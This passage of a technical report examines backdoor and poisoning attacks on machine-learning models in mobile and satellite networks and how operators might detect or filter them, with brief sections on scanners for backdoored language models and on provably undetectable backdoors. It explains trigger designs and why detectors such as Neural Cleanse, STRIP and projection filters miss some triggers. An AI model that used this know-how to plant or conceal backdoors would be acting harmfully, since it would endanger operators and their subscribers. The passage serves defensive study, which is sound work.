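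The companies also plan to identify compatible halves with a pairing ID. A matching ID shows that both halves came from the same dataset or reference model, but not that the source was sound. One option in 3GPP's draft would keep the old ID when the sender adds new examples to a dataset, as long as the decoder remains compatible. A phone company that recorded only the ID would then have no record of the change.

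The same draft proposes that the sender include a performance target, such as an average SGCS. An average can hide a small number of complete failures. For example, a pair that scores 0.90 on 99 per cent of channels and 0 on the rest still averages 0.891. Separate training also normally reduces accuracy. The loss ranged from zero to about 5 per cent in the Release 18 results that the draft quotes, so a 1 per cent drop would probably not cause concern. Some members also wanted scores at chosen percentiles, which would help if they included the lowest few per cent.

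A fully specified reference model would avoid private datasets and let outsiders examine it. It would also give every attacker a good starting point for copying a vendor's model, since vendors would train their products to work with the reference model.

Some designs need no matching pair of models. In *Large and Small Model Collaboration for Air Interface* (2025), the phone compresses its report with a random projection, and only the base station has a learned model. *Study on Downlink CSI compression* (2025) describes a statistical method that recalculates the compression for each report and sends the matrix needed to reverse it. This method has no trained model for a supplier to poison, but the matrix takes up space in every report.

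### Backdoors in signal classifiers

Most backdoor research on the radio link concerns models that classify signals, such as modulation classifiers, which identify how a transmitter has encoded bits in a radio wave. A phone on an ordinary 5G connection does not need a modulation classifier, because the base station specifies which scheme to use. These classifiers are more useful for monitoring spectrum and identifying unknown transmissions.

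*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the distortion of a power amplifier. An amplifier clips any part of a signal above its limit. In the simulation, the attacker raised the parts within 10 per cent of the limit to just above it, so that the amplifier clipped them too, and relabelled those parts as the target modulation scheme. The training set had 10,000 signal blocks and 11 modulation schemes.

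To trigger the backdoor, the attacker trained a second neural network to imitate the amplifier, used it to calculate the distortion, and transmitted that distortion at the same time as a legitimate signal. With 5 per cent of the blocks poisoned and moderate noise, the model gave about 95 per cent of triggered signals the attacker's label. Two earlier attacks needed 12 and 15 per cent poisoning for the same result. The success rate stayed above 92 per cent over a wide range of noise levels, and accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2 per cent of an unpoisoned model's.

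Three standard detection methods failed. Neural Cleanse searches for a label that an unusually small change can produce, and flags any label with an anomaly score above 2; here the scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.13. STRIP disturbs each input and measures how much the predictions vary. Its average was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, too close to tell them apart. Activation clustering found no separate groups in the network's internal values. According to Salmi and Bogucka, Neural Cleanse could not reproduce the clipping as a pattern added to the signal. They say STRIP failed because the trigger changes a signal's amplitude but not its underlying structure, and activation clustering failed because the distortion spreads over many frequencies and resembles natural distortion.

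The paper presents the attack as needing no access to the finished dataset, but the attacker still changes labels and trains the model. The evidence therefore fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider with a transmitter. The live trigger must also arrive together with the legitimate signal. Based on earlier work, the paper assumes that the changing radio channel does not spoil the trigger, but checking this would require an over-the-air test.

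Other studies have extended backdoors to models that carry data over the air. *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG* (2022) used a shift in the signal's phase to trigger a backdoor in a learned transmitter and receiver. The attack worked best when the poisoned share was neither too low nor too high. Similarly, the backdoor in MalO-RAN's slicing xApp failed at both 0.5 and 25 per cent. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) uses the radio channel itself as the trigger, so the attacker does not have to alter the transmitted image.

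### Attacks on channel reports and beam selection

None of the studies discussed here tests a poisoned or backdoored CSI compression pair. The closest precedent is *BAAAN* (2020), which planted backdoors in image autoencoders, the same type of encoder and decoder. The backdoored autoencoders reconstructed clean images well, but when an image contained a small coloured square, they produced a picture of the attacker's choice with almost no error. Channel data differ from photographs, but the method does not obviously depend on the input being a picture.

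The evidence on evasion is better. *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020) describes an attack that disturbs the phone's compressed channel estimate on its way to the base station. Modern networks protect that message with error checks and retransmission, so Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, instead attacked the pilots, the signals the phone uses to estimate the channel. The phone then compresses a wrong estimate correctly and delivers it without bit errors, so the error checks don't catch it.

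In the simulation, an attacker transmitting with 40 per cent of the pilots' energy reduced SGCS from 0.921 to 0.485 and the achievable data rate by 26 per cent. Random noise with the same energy lowered SGCS only to 0.911. The learned models contributed to the damage, since a signal designed to spoil the phone's estimate as much as possible did less harm to the final result (an SGCS of 0.570) than signals designed with the encoder and decoder in mind.

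The attacker had the advantage of knowing both halves of the model, transmitting in step with the pilots from 32 antennas, and having on average as strong a path to the phone as the base station did. When it had no line of sight and knew only the statistics of its own path, the data rate dropped by just 2 per cent. Zhai and colleagues then retrained the encoder and decoder on contaminated pilots, which reduced the reconstruction error by 42 to 58 per cent, even against new attacks designed for the retrained pair. In a commercial network, the phone company and the network vendor would have to coordinate that retraining.

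For beam selection, too, the studies discussed here cover only evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (2021) reported that a standard attack made a beam-prediction model's error about 40 times as large. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G* (2021) reported an attack that misled a model for picking the best beam when a phone first connects. A backdoor in such a model is plausible because researchers have already poisoned similar classifiers, but these studies don't test for one. They don't test positioning models either.

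### Satellites and high-altitude platforms

A non-terrestrial network may use learned models for several tasks. Beam scheduling decides which areas a satellite serves and when. Handover moves a phone from one satellite to the next, which happens often because low-orbit satellites cross the sky in minutes. Interference detection looks for unwanted signals and could use a classifier like the one Salmi and Bogucka poisoned. On-board processing decodes or filters signals in space. None of the satellite studies discussed here tested a poisoned model for beam scheduling, handover or interference detection, so the risks below are inferred from ground networks and from how satellites operate.

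A model is harder to replace on board a satellite than on the ground. Some satellites only relay signals to a base station on the ground, where the operator can replace a model as easily as in any other network. For a model on board, the operator has to wait until the satellite is in contact with a ground station. A satellite 600 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 97 minutes, and a ground station that can reach it from 10 degrees above the horizon has contact for at most about eight and a half minutes per pass. If the operator discovers a fault just after contact ends, it can't use that station to replace the model or restore the old version for nearly an hour and a half, and often much longer, because the Earth turns and the next orbit may miss the station.

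Adding ground stations or links between satellites shortens the wait. However, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharded Blockchain-Based Secure Federated Learning Framework for LEO Satellite Networks*, consider the links between satellites more vulnerable than connections on the ground.

The same satellite is visible from places up to about 1,760 kilometres from the point below it, an area of nearly 10 million square kilometres. Its beams may serve only part of that area at once, but a bad scheduling decision can still affect far more people than one in a single cell on the ground. The satellite also has limited power and computing capacity, and checks on a model compete with traffic for both. An operator could run the heavier checks on the ground before upload, but these would not detect later changes to the file.

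An attacker's hardest problem is getting the trigger into the live inputs, and the satellite's orbit could also offer a way to do this. A beam scheduler takes the satellite's position as an input, so a backdoor triggered by a particular stretch of the orbit would activate whenever the satellite passed over the chosen region, even if the attacker had no access to the live data. But orbits are predictable, so the operator could test the model in simulation at every position the satellite will occupy. Such exhaustive testing is impossible for inputs as irregular as cell traffic, so a trigger that combined position with an unusual pattern of demand would be much harder to find.

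High-altitude platforms are aircraft or balloons that stay in the stratosphere, roughly 20 kilometres up. They remain near one area, so the operator can keep in contact and land them for repairs. With the same 10-degree elevation limit, a platform reaches places about 110 kilometres away. Power is still limited, but otherwise the risks of a poisoned model on a platform are closer to those in a large ground cell than to those on a satellite.

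### Training shared among satellites

Satellites can also train a shared model by federated learning, where one participant can distort the average, as in the core network. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones were enough to make a backdoor work half the time, while an attack through the training data alone needed 400. A constellation has far fewer members, so a single compromised satellite would make up a larger share. If most of the satellites run one manufacturer's software, a single poisoned update could give attackers control of the majority.

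Research on satellite training does not always consider attackers who try to corrupt the model. *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning in LEO Constellations* (2023) describes a method that combines the updates in orbit and protects them from eavesdroppers, but it assumes that every satellite follows the training procedure. The malicious insiders it considers only try to learn other satellites' data.

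Wu and colleagues address poisoning. They argue that schemes that send models to ground stations for validation do not account for how little contact time a satellite has. They propose a blockchain that the satellites maintain themselves, each with a specific role. A blockchain can preserve a record of which satellite sent which update, but the satellites must still decide whether an update is harmful, and they have little computing power to spare.

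Like satellites, vehicles on the ground move and exchange models with changing neighbours. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), attackers relabelled threats as harmless in the training data of some vehicles. The more vehicles they controlled and the more labels they changed, the more often the network classified real threats as harmless. Satellites, however, follow fixed orbits and meet the same neighbours on a known schedule, so a poisoned model could spread among them at a different rate, which can't be inferred from the vehicle results.

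## Testing a delivered model before it goes live

The safest time to examine a model is between delivery and activation, when no customer depends on it and a model meant for a satellite is still on the ground. How much an operator can learn in that time depends on what the supplier hands over.

### What the buyer can see

Some suppliers deliver only a sealed program that accepts inputs and returns outputs, like the frozen binaries that Uddin and colleagues describe. Others might include the weights, or even the training data and code. Buyers and suppliers usually settle this in the contract before testing starts.

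| What the buyer has | Tests it can run | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Replaying recorded telemetry, trying chosen input values, emulator trials, trigger searches that only run the model | Any trigger outside the inputs tried |
| Weights as well | Trigger reconstruction that follows the model's gradients, scanners that compare its weights with those of known models | Backdoors unlike those the method looks for |
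| Training data and code as well | Searches for suspicious rewards or labels, retraining and comparison | Tampering outside the data and code that the supplier disclosed |

A buyer with the training data and code can look for rewards outside their natural range, which would expose SleeperNets in its original form. The buyer can also retrain the model and compare its decisions with those of the delivered model. Comparing weights would not work, because training starts from random numbers and produces different weights each time, even without tampering. If the poison is in the data, however, the retrained model will have the backdoor too, and the comparison will not reveal it.

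*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme created by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations often get them from outside vendors and open repositories, with little or no view of how they were trained.

### The arithmetic of acceptance tests

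Suppose a trigger appears in a test with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that N of them all miss it is

(1 − p)^N

| Chance of the trigger per test | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 100,000 tests | Missed by 10 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

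If each test has a probability p of setting off a backdoor's trigger, a tester needs about 3/p tests to reduce the chance of missing the backdoor to 5 per cent. An xApp that receives telemetry every 250 milliseconds makes 345,600 decisions a day, so at that rate the tests would take almost nine days if p were one in a million.

That estimate is optimistic. Consecutive reports from one cell resemble each other, so a day of telemetry contains far fewer than 345,600 independent tests. The formula also holds only if the tester recognises the harmful action, which may be difficult because allocating three resource blocks to the broadband slice is sensible when nobody is using it.

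A more basic problem is that p measures how often the trigger appears in the test, which has no bearing on how often an attacker will use it. Ten million clean results would show that the backdoor rarely fires by accident, but an attacker with access to the live telemetry could still fire it at will.

The first MalO-RAN trigger is 19 connected devices with a power headroom of 15. Both values are valid, but neither occurs in the recorded data, so p is zero there and the chance of a miss is (1 − 0)^N = 1, however often the buyer replays the recording. This is an inference from the published trigger and dataset, since Lacava and colleagues did not run an acceptance test.

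### Inputs missing from the recording

The same trigger looks easy to find if the tester doesn't rely on recorded data. Lacava and colleagues chose the number of devices and the power headroom for it partly because the two are weakly correlated, and they expected both to have only a weak influence on a good policy. A tester can therefore change measurements that should have little effect and check whether the model's decision changes sharply.

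The 20 possible device counts and 32 possible whole-number headrooms make 640 combinations. Testing every combination in five different recorded states, each with heavy broadband demand, takes 3,200 runs. The poisoned controllers responded to the trigger about 91 per cent of the time, so if the responses are independent, the chance that the trigger fails in all five states is 0.09⁵, or about 6 in a million.

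The tester would not know in advance which two measurements to vary. The dataset has 20 measurements, which form 190 pairs. With 32 levels for each measurement, testing all the pairs takes 194,560 runs per starting state, and testing all groups of three takes about 37 million. An ordinary computer can run a network with two layers of 64 neurons that many times within minutes.

The number of combinations of input values grows very quickly when the trigger is a pattern over time. The xApp in ORAN-DEFEND reads 160 numbers, which at 32 levels each have 32¹⁶⁰ combinations, a figure with 241 digits. No tester can try more than a tiny share of them.

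A controller that nobody has tampered with may also behave strangely on inputs that were absent from its training data, so a strange decision does not prove tampering. Dropping to the same allocation from many different starting states would be better evidence of it. Even that could be just a defect, though a defect is also a good reason for the operator to send the model back.

### Reconstructing the trigger

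A buyer who has a model's weights can use them to search for a backdoor's trigger instead of guessing it. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) does this. It failed against Salmi and Bogucka's backdoor in a signal classifier, but later methods have kept its basic idea. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) groups it with the later ABS and PICCOLO as methods that optimise over the delivered model.

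The tester starts with some clean inputs x and picks a label y. The method looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each input, and a replacement pattern d. Together they produce an altered input:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Where the mask is 0, the original measurement stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The method then adjusts m and d to minimise

the average of L(f(x′), y) + λ Σ m

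The first term, L, is the model's error when y is treated as the correct label, so it is small when the model gives the altered inputs the label y. The second term adds up the mask, which penalises changes to many inputs, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The tester repeats the search for every label and records the size of each final mask.

In a backdoored model, one label should need a much smaller mask than the others, because the attacker has already built a shortcut to it. The method compares the sizes with an outlier score:

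score(y) = |size(y) − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. A label is suspicious if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a traffic classifier has six labels whose masks have sizes 2, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. The median is 10 and the distances from it are 8, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1. The first label scores 8 / 1.4826 = 5.4, well above the threshold. If the sizes were instead 4, 7, 10, 10, 13 and 16, the MAD would be 3 and the smallest mask would score only 6 / 4.45 = 1.35. If that label had a backdoor, the test would miss it because the other masks naturally vary so much in size.

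The score is useless for a model with only two outputs, such as the two-action xApp on which Uddin and colleagues tested their filter. The two mask sizes are equally far from their median, so both labels always score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. The buyer would need to compare the masks with those of other models that do the same job instead.

The method also relies on the trigger being a single small change that activates the backdoor on most inputs. Many triggers are like this, but an attacker who knows how a scanner works can choose one that isn't. Backdoors published in 2026 have passed leading scanners.

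### Scanners that examine the weights

A weight scanner examines a delivered model's weights without running the model. Its developers train a collection of clean and backdoored reference models, measure statistics of their weights, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. The buyer then applies the classifier to the delivered model's weights. This is quick, but the developers must first train the reference models, which should resemble the product under test.

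The TrojAI programme compared such scanners with trigger reconstruction on a large scale. It started with detection in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of model and attempts to remove backdoors. Competing teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. This is a harder test than those in most academic papers, since researchers often choose the backdoors they test their own methods on. NIST, the US standards institute, published the rankings.

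Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with a reference set and was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. There is still no reliable way to remove a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance, and some of the harmful behaviour may survive the attempt. An operator that finds a backdoor should therefore reject the model rather than try to repair it, if it has the choice.

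The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a false shortcut from its training data. An attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. A scanner may therefore flag a model from an honest supplier, so a buyer cannot treat an alarm as proof of tampering.

If backdoors are rare, most of the models a scanner flags can be clean. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean ones and probably the backdoored one. A flagged model would therefore be about 98 per cent likely to be clean. A flag justifies a closer look, but an operator that accused suppliers on this evidence alone would nearly always be wrong.

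### From images to telemetry and control

Reese and colleagues found that detection methods that work on images often fail on language. Adapting the same general technique to a new type of model also took the teams considerable work. The programme included reinforcement learning, and *TrojDRL*'s first author, Panagiota Kiourti, was on one of the teams. But radio controllers would still be a new domain, with different inputs and a different definition of a mistake.

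The slicing controller in MalO-RAN is tiny by current standards, which suits weight analysis, and its code is public. A test laboratory could train a few hundred clean and poisoned slicing controllers and use them as a reference set for building a scanner. It is unclear whether such a scanner would recognise a backdoor from a different attack, or one in a supplier's own neural-network design. Suppliers may also be reluctant to reveal their designs.

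Trigger reconstruction should suit MalO-RAN's triggers, because they replace a few measurements with fixed values, as the mask does. But small input changes can also legitimately alter a slicing controller's output. If the search sets the broadband slice's queue and requested capacity to zero, a sound controller will give that slice the minimum of 3 blocks. The search may find this change first, and it could be as small as the trigger. A tester could exclude measurements of demand from the mask, but would then miss a trigger that used them. Image classifiers rarely have this problem, because a small patch in the corner of a photograph shouldn't change what the photograph shows.

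Controllers also act over time, so a backdoor may need a sequence of inputs to trigger it, and the damage may appear only several steps later. *Plan2Cleanse* looks for such sequences with Monte Carlo planning, a search that simulates many possible sequences and spends more effort on the promising ones. In simulated O-RAN networks with stealthy backdoors, it raised the rate of successful trigger detection by more than 61.4 percentage points. A search of this kind only has to run the policy, so it could work on a sealed binary. However, it needs a simulator close enough to the real network and a score that distinguishes harmful behaviour from a reasonable response to bad radio conditions. Of the methods discussed here, it is the best match for a delivered xApp, although a simulation is weaker evidence than a trial on products from several suppliers.

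Researchers are developing separate scanners for language models. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods obsolete for these models because there are so many possible text inputs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), warning signs include an unusual attention pattern when the trigger is present and a tendency to reproduce the poisoned training text. An operator could use such a scanner on a language model that writes rApps, but not on the MalO-RAN controller, which has no attention layers and produces no text.

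### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Better scanners can't fully solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about what a dishonest trainer can do.

The first applies to any classifier and concerns a buyer who sees only inputs and outputs. It relies on digital signatures, in which a secret key produces a signature and a public key checks it. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. A tester without the secret key cannot produce one, and so cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. If a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, then p in the acceptance formula is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and no feasible N gives a meaningful chance of finding the backdoor.

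The second result covers a buyer who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain methods that learn over random features, where the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training program and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoored model is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one.

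Both proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Online banking relies on the same kinds of assumption, so an operator has little reason to dismiss them here. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, on these assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is a fair summary for a buyer without the weights, but for a buyer with them it holds only for the training methods they analysed. The second proof doesn't cover the MalO-RAN controller, because all its layers were adjusted in training, but its backdoors may still be hard to detect.

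Such an attack may be difficult in a radio network, because the signature must reach the model unchanged and measurement noise, rounding and averaging all alter telemetry. An attacker who writes directly to the shared data layer could deliver an exact signature, but someone who can only influence the measurements by moving phones around probably couldn't.

In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko responds to the theorem for the case where the attacker works only through poisoned labels. If training on labelled examples can teach the model the hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the poisoning does not create a backdoor.

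The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two rules, one easy and one hard, that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together with the easy rule and stayed at chance level with the hard one.

The argument seems sound within its limits, but an operator at the acceptance stage can make little use of it without labelled trigger examples. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't supply them and suggests red teams and post-incident investigations as sources. In MalO-RAN, 1 per cent of the dataset is about 355,000 poisoned observations. If the result carries over to controllers poisoned through their rewards, which the experiments did not test, a defender might need up to that many examples. Collecting that many at four reports a second would take a full day of continuous attack.

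A dishonest supplier can also write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as in Goldwasser's second result, and Kaneko's analysis covers neither. Kaneko's result is more relevant to an attacker who poisons a public dataset but takes no part in the training.

### Emulators and isolated cells

Lacava and colleagues point out that researchers cannot run poisoning experiments on a production network, because any loss of performance would affect subscribers. Operators have the same reason to test a new xApp outside their live network first. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, summarized conference talks in *2026.02 IORS* (2026). One presenter called for tests in realistic emulated environments before any live deployment. The summary also mentions digital twins, which are simulations that mimic a particular operator's network.

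An emulator shows the tester the consequences of the controller's decisions. A bad allocation slows the downloads and changes the next report, whereas in a replay the next observation is the same whatever the controller decides. The tester can also create rare situations, such as a crowded cell next to an empty one, and measure what users would have experienced.

The emulator runs in real time, which limits the number of tests. At four decisions a second, testing every pair of measurements would take 194,560 runs and 13.5 hours, and testing every group of three would take 37 million runs and 108 days. It makes sense to run the broad sweep on the model alone and save the emulator for suspicious results and behaviour that develops over time.

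Tests on an emulator may also miss the same conditions the supplier missed. The headroom values missing from the MalO-RAN dataset could well be a quirk of its emulated set-up. A buyer who tests on the same emulator with the same base station software might never see a headroom of 15 either, unless they insert it into the telemetry. According to the conference summary, operators' own data are sensitive and scarce, so developers often have to simulate them.

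The operator can test the xApp in an isolated cell, using its own phones and a real base station of the type used in its network. The cell can be in a shielded room or at a site without customers. The telemetry then has the ranges and faults of real equipment. But a test cell has few users and covers a small set of conditions, so the test is more likely to catch a model that doesn't suit the network than one with a deliberate backdoor.

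As a last step, the operator can feed the model live telemetry from many cells without acting on its decisions. The model would make about a billion decisions for a hundred cells in 30 days. This gives a much better picture of its normal behaviour, at no risk to customers. The test will still miss an attacker who waits until the model is in control.

### What O-RAN's specifications test

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 7.0 of the O-RAN Alliance's test document, which is more than 170 pages long. About one page covers machine-learning security, with an overview and a single clause on data poisoning, whereas the bill of materials has ten clauses. The headings in the chapter on xApps cover the application's signature, the format of its ID and whether its certificate contains that ID, but not the decisions that an xApp makes.

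The test that comes closest to checking a model's inputs applies to the near-real-time controller. The tester sends the controller malformed data, data designed to exploit known vulnerabilities, and values at the limits of the allowed range, then checks that it rejects or handles them correctly. A controller that passed should reject MalO-RAN's second trigger but would probably accept the first, since a boundary test would try 0 and 31 for the headroom and 1 and 20 for the devices.

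By February 2026, the document had reached version 12.0, so the part on machine learning may have grown. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's mandatory security requirements already go further than the 2025 tests. They include data poisoning prevention, adversarial training, explainable models and robust models. Most of these are techniques or general goals. A laboratory could check that a supplier had used adversarial training, but to pass or fail a model it would need a specified attack size and minimum accuracy, which the list doesn't give.

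Independent certification is starting with other parts of the network. Operators want third-party testers to certify equipment, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE is setting up an assurance programme with the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. The plan for 2026 covers the radio unit, the distributed unit and the service management and orchestration (SMO) framework. In July, the alliance announced the programme's first version for the radio unit, with its own test cases. NIST is separately evaluating the alliance's testing and certification for gaps, with US government networks in mind.

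The 2026 plan includes neither the near-real-time controller nor the xApps that run on it.

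## Filtering inputs and limiting actions in the running network

A backdoor that survives acceptance testing does nothing until its trigger arrives in the telemetry. An operator can filter the telemetry to remove the trigger before it reaches the model. The operator can also limit which of the model's decisions the network will carry out, so that a missed trigger does less harm.

### How ORAN-DEFEND cleans a telemetry window

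Uddin and colleagues designed ORAN-DEFEND, a filter for operators that have an xApp only as a sealed binary. It intercepts each window of telemetry and passes a cleaned version to the xApp. The filter relies on the tendency of measurements in a healthy cell to move together. When a phone's signal gets stronger, for example, the base station can use a faster transmission setting and the bitrate rises. Clean windows therefore vary in far fewer ways than their 160 numbers would allow.

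Before the xApp goes live, the operator runs it somewhere free of triggers, such as a test cell, and records clean windows of data. Each window covers 20 time steps of eight measurements: bitrate, error rate and transmission setting for both uplink and downlink, plus received power and downlink signal quality. The operator scales all 160 values to the same average and spread. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then finds the direction in which the windows vary most, the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The filter keeps the top 20 directions.

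Let μ be the average clean window and U the matrix whose columns are the 20 directions. For each new window s, the filter computes

ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

ρ(s) = ‖s − ŝ‖

The product Uᵀ(s − μ) gives the window's position along each of the 20 directions, and multiplying by U turns those 20 numbers back into a window of 160. The filter discards everything else, and the residual ρ is the length of the discarded part. The xApp always receives ŝ, but the filter also raises an alert if ρ is above a threshold. Uddin and colleagues set the threshold so that ρ falls below it for 99 per cent of the clean windows.

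Filtering each window takes about 6,400 multiplications, which any modern processor can do in far less than the 10 milliseconds of the fastest xApp loop. Uddin and colleagues base their claim of compatibility on this low operation count, but did not time the filter on a live controller.

### One trigger removed and one that survives

Suppose a window has only two values, bitrate and signal quality, each scaled to have an average of zero. In clean data they rise and fall together along the direction u = (0.8, 0.6). The alert threshold is 0.3, and the true window is (1.6, 1.2), which lies exactly on the line along u.

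An attacker adds (−0.6, 0.8), which changes the report to (1.0, 2.0), where the signal is too good for the bitrate. Its position along u is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.0, so the filter returns 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). This is the true window, so the filter has removed the trigger. The discarded part has length 1, which raises an alert.

If the attacker adds (−2.4, −1.8) instead, the report becomes (−0.8, −0.6). Its position along u is −1.0, and the filter returns (−0.8, −0.6) unchanged. The residual is zero, so there is no alert. The false report looks like an honest one from a cell with poor radio conditions.

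### The test with four backdoor families

Uddin and colleagues used 16,482 windows recorded on the Colosseum emulator and an xApp that could either maintain or degrade service. They planted backdoors with versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. The trigger lowered the bitrate and transmission setting and raised the error rate. They ran 80 episodes of 50 steps for each condition.

The main test used only the part of this change that lay outside the main directions of normal variation. The filter then restored 100 per cent of the lost return for all four families and reduced harmful actions by at least 99.5 per cent. The residual separated triggered windows from clean ones almost perfectly. But a filter that discards everything outside those directions must remove a trigger that lies entirely outside them, so the result mostly confirms that the calculation works.

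The lost return is also a poor measure of service to users. The researchers subtracted a fixed penalty each time the xApp took the harmful action. With a penalty of 0.12, the return under attack was −4.91, but with no penalty it was −0.16. Fifty penalties of 0.12, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, add up to 4.74, so nearly all of the loss comes from the penalty. Recovery in this test therefore mostly measures how many harmful actions the filter prevented.

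The researchers then let the trigger change the measurements freely, including along the main directions. The table shows how much of each trigger's length lay outside those directions, and how much a projection would leave in place. Because the two parts are at right angles, the squares of their shares add up to 1, rather than the shares themselves. For example, the shares for SleeperNets are 0.674 and √(1 − 0.674²) = 0.74.

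| Attack | Trigger outside normal variation | Trigger left after projection | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |

Uddin and colleagues conclude that the share outside normal variation determines recovery, whichever attack planted the backdoor. The geometry supports this conclusion, but the evidence consists of four data points, each from a different attack. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 7.5 per cent for SleeperNets under what appear to be the same conditions, and the paper does not explain the difference.

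The alerts also failed. For SleeperNets, Q-Incept and TrojDRL, the residual distinguished triggered windows from clean ones little better than chance. Triggered windows sometimes had smaller residuals because the false readings followed the normal pattern more closely than real ones do.

### What the autoencoder adds

The autoencoder in the last column is a neural network that compresses a window to 24 numbers and then reconstructs it. Uddin and colleagues trained it only on clean windows. A projection accepts any point along the main directions, however unlikely, while an autoencoder can learn a curved pattern and where real windows fall on it. Running the projection after the autoencoder gave similar results, with recovery between 93.8 and 100 per cent.

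The reconstruction lost about an eighth of the normal variation, with a mean squared error of 0.124 on values scaled to a variance of 1. This loss hardly matters in a test where the right action is always to maintain service. A filter that replaced every window with the same harmless one would also score 100 per cent. But a slicing xApp that chooses among 21 allocations needs data on how much capacity each slice requires, and the test can't measure whether enough of that information survives.

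It also didn't measure the filtered xApp on clean telemetry. *Plan2Cleanse* measured performance on clean inputs in Atari games, for the earlier projection method that ORAN-DEFEND builds on. Without any attack, the filter lowered the average score from 1.000 to 0.973 in Pong and from 22.93 to 21.46 in Breakout, a loss of 3 and 6 per cent. An operator's xApp would perform somewhat worse all the time, although the figures may be different for radio telemetry.

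Uddin and colleagues also trained a small classifier that perfectly separated clean from triggered windows for all four families. It used ratios between measurements and checks for physical consistency. But they trained it on both clean and triggered windows, and an operator who has never seen the trigger has no triggered windows to train on.

None of these tests included an attacker who designed the trigger to pass the autoencoder. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, treats triggers that occur within a model's normal data as a greater threat than those outside it. If the trigger is a rare but genuine combination of readings, a filter that removes it will also remove true information.

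A projection could have difficulty removing MalO-RAN's plausible trigger, which uses a device count and a power headroom that never occur in the recordings. Both values lie between others that do occur, so a filter that keeps both directions of variation would let the trigger through. An autoencoder might learn where the gaps are. This is an inference from the published data, since ORAN-DEFEND's eight measurements include neither device count nor power headroom.

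### Clean data and other limits

The filter's performance depends on its calibration data. Uddin and colleagues repeated the fit on data in which 10 per cent of the windows contained the trigger. For triggers outside normal variation, recovery stayed at 100 per cent. With the unrestricted BadRL trigger, it fell from 99.9 per cent to zero, because the filter had learned the trigger as part of normal variation. An operator that calibrates on live telemetry therefore risks including an attacker's trigger, but data from a test cell may not include the crowds or faults of a real network.

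The paper reports full recovery with a calibration set of only eight items, which it describes as states in one place and episodes in another. Eight states would give eight windows, which can define at most seven directions once the average is subtracted, and the filter has 20. The figure probably means eight episodes, or about 400 windows.

There is also a formal guarantee for triggers outside normal variation:

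loss of return ≤ L / (1 − γ)² × √(discarded variance) + estimation error

L limits how sharply the xApp's output can change with its input. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee multiplies L by 10,000. Rewards between −1 and 1 can't produce a difference in return of much more than 200, so the guarantee is useful only if L times the square root of the discarded variance is below about 0.02. The guarantee explains why the filter should keep directions with a lot of variation, but it may not give an operator a usable limit on the harm.

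All these results come from recorded data. The filter has yet to run on a live controller, where the xApp's decisions would change the next measurements.

### Why TrojDRL worked here

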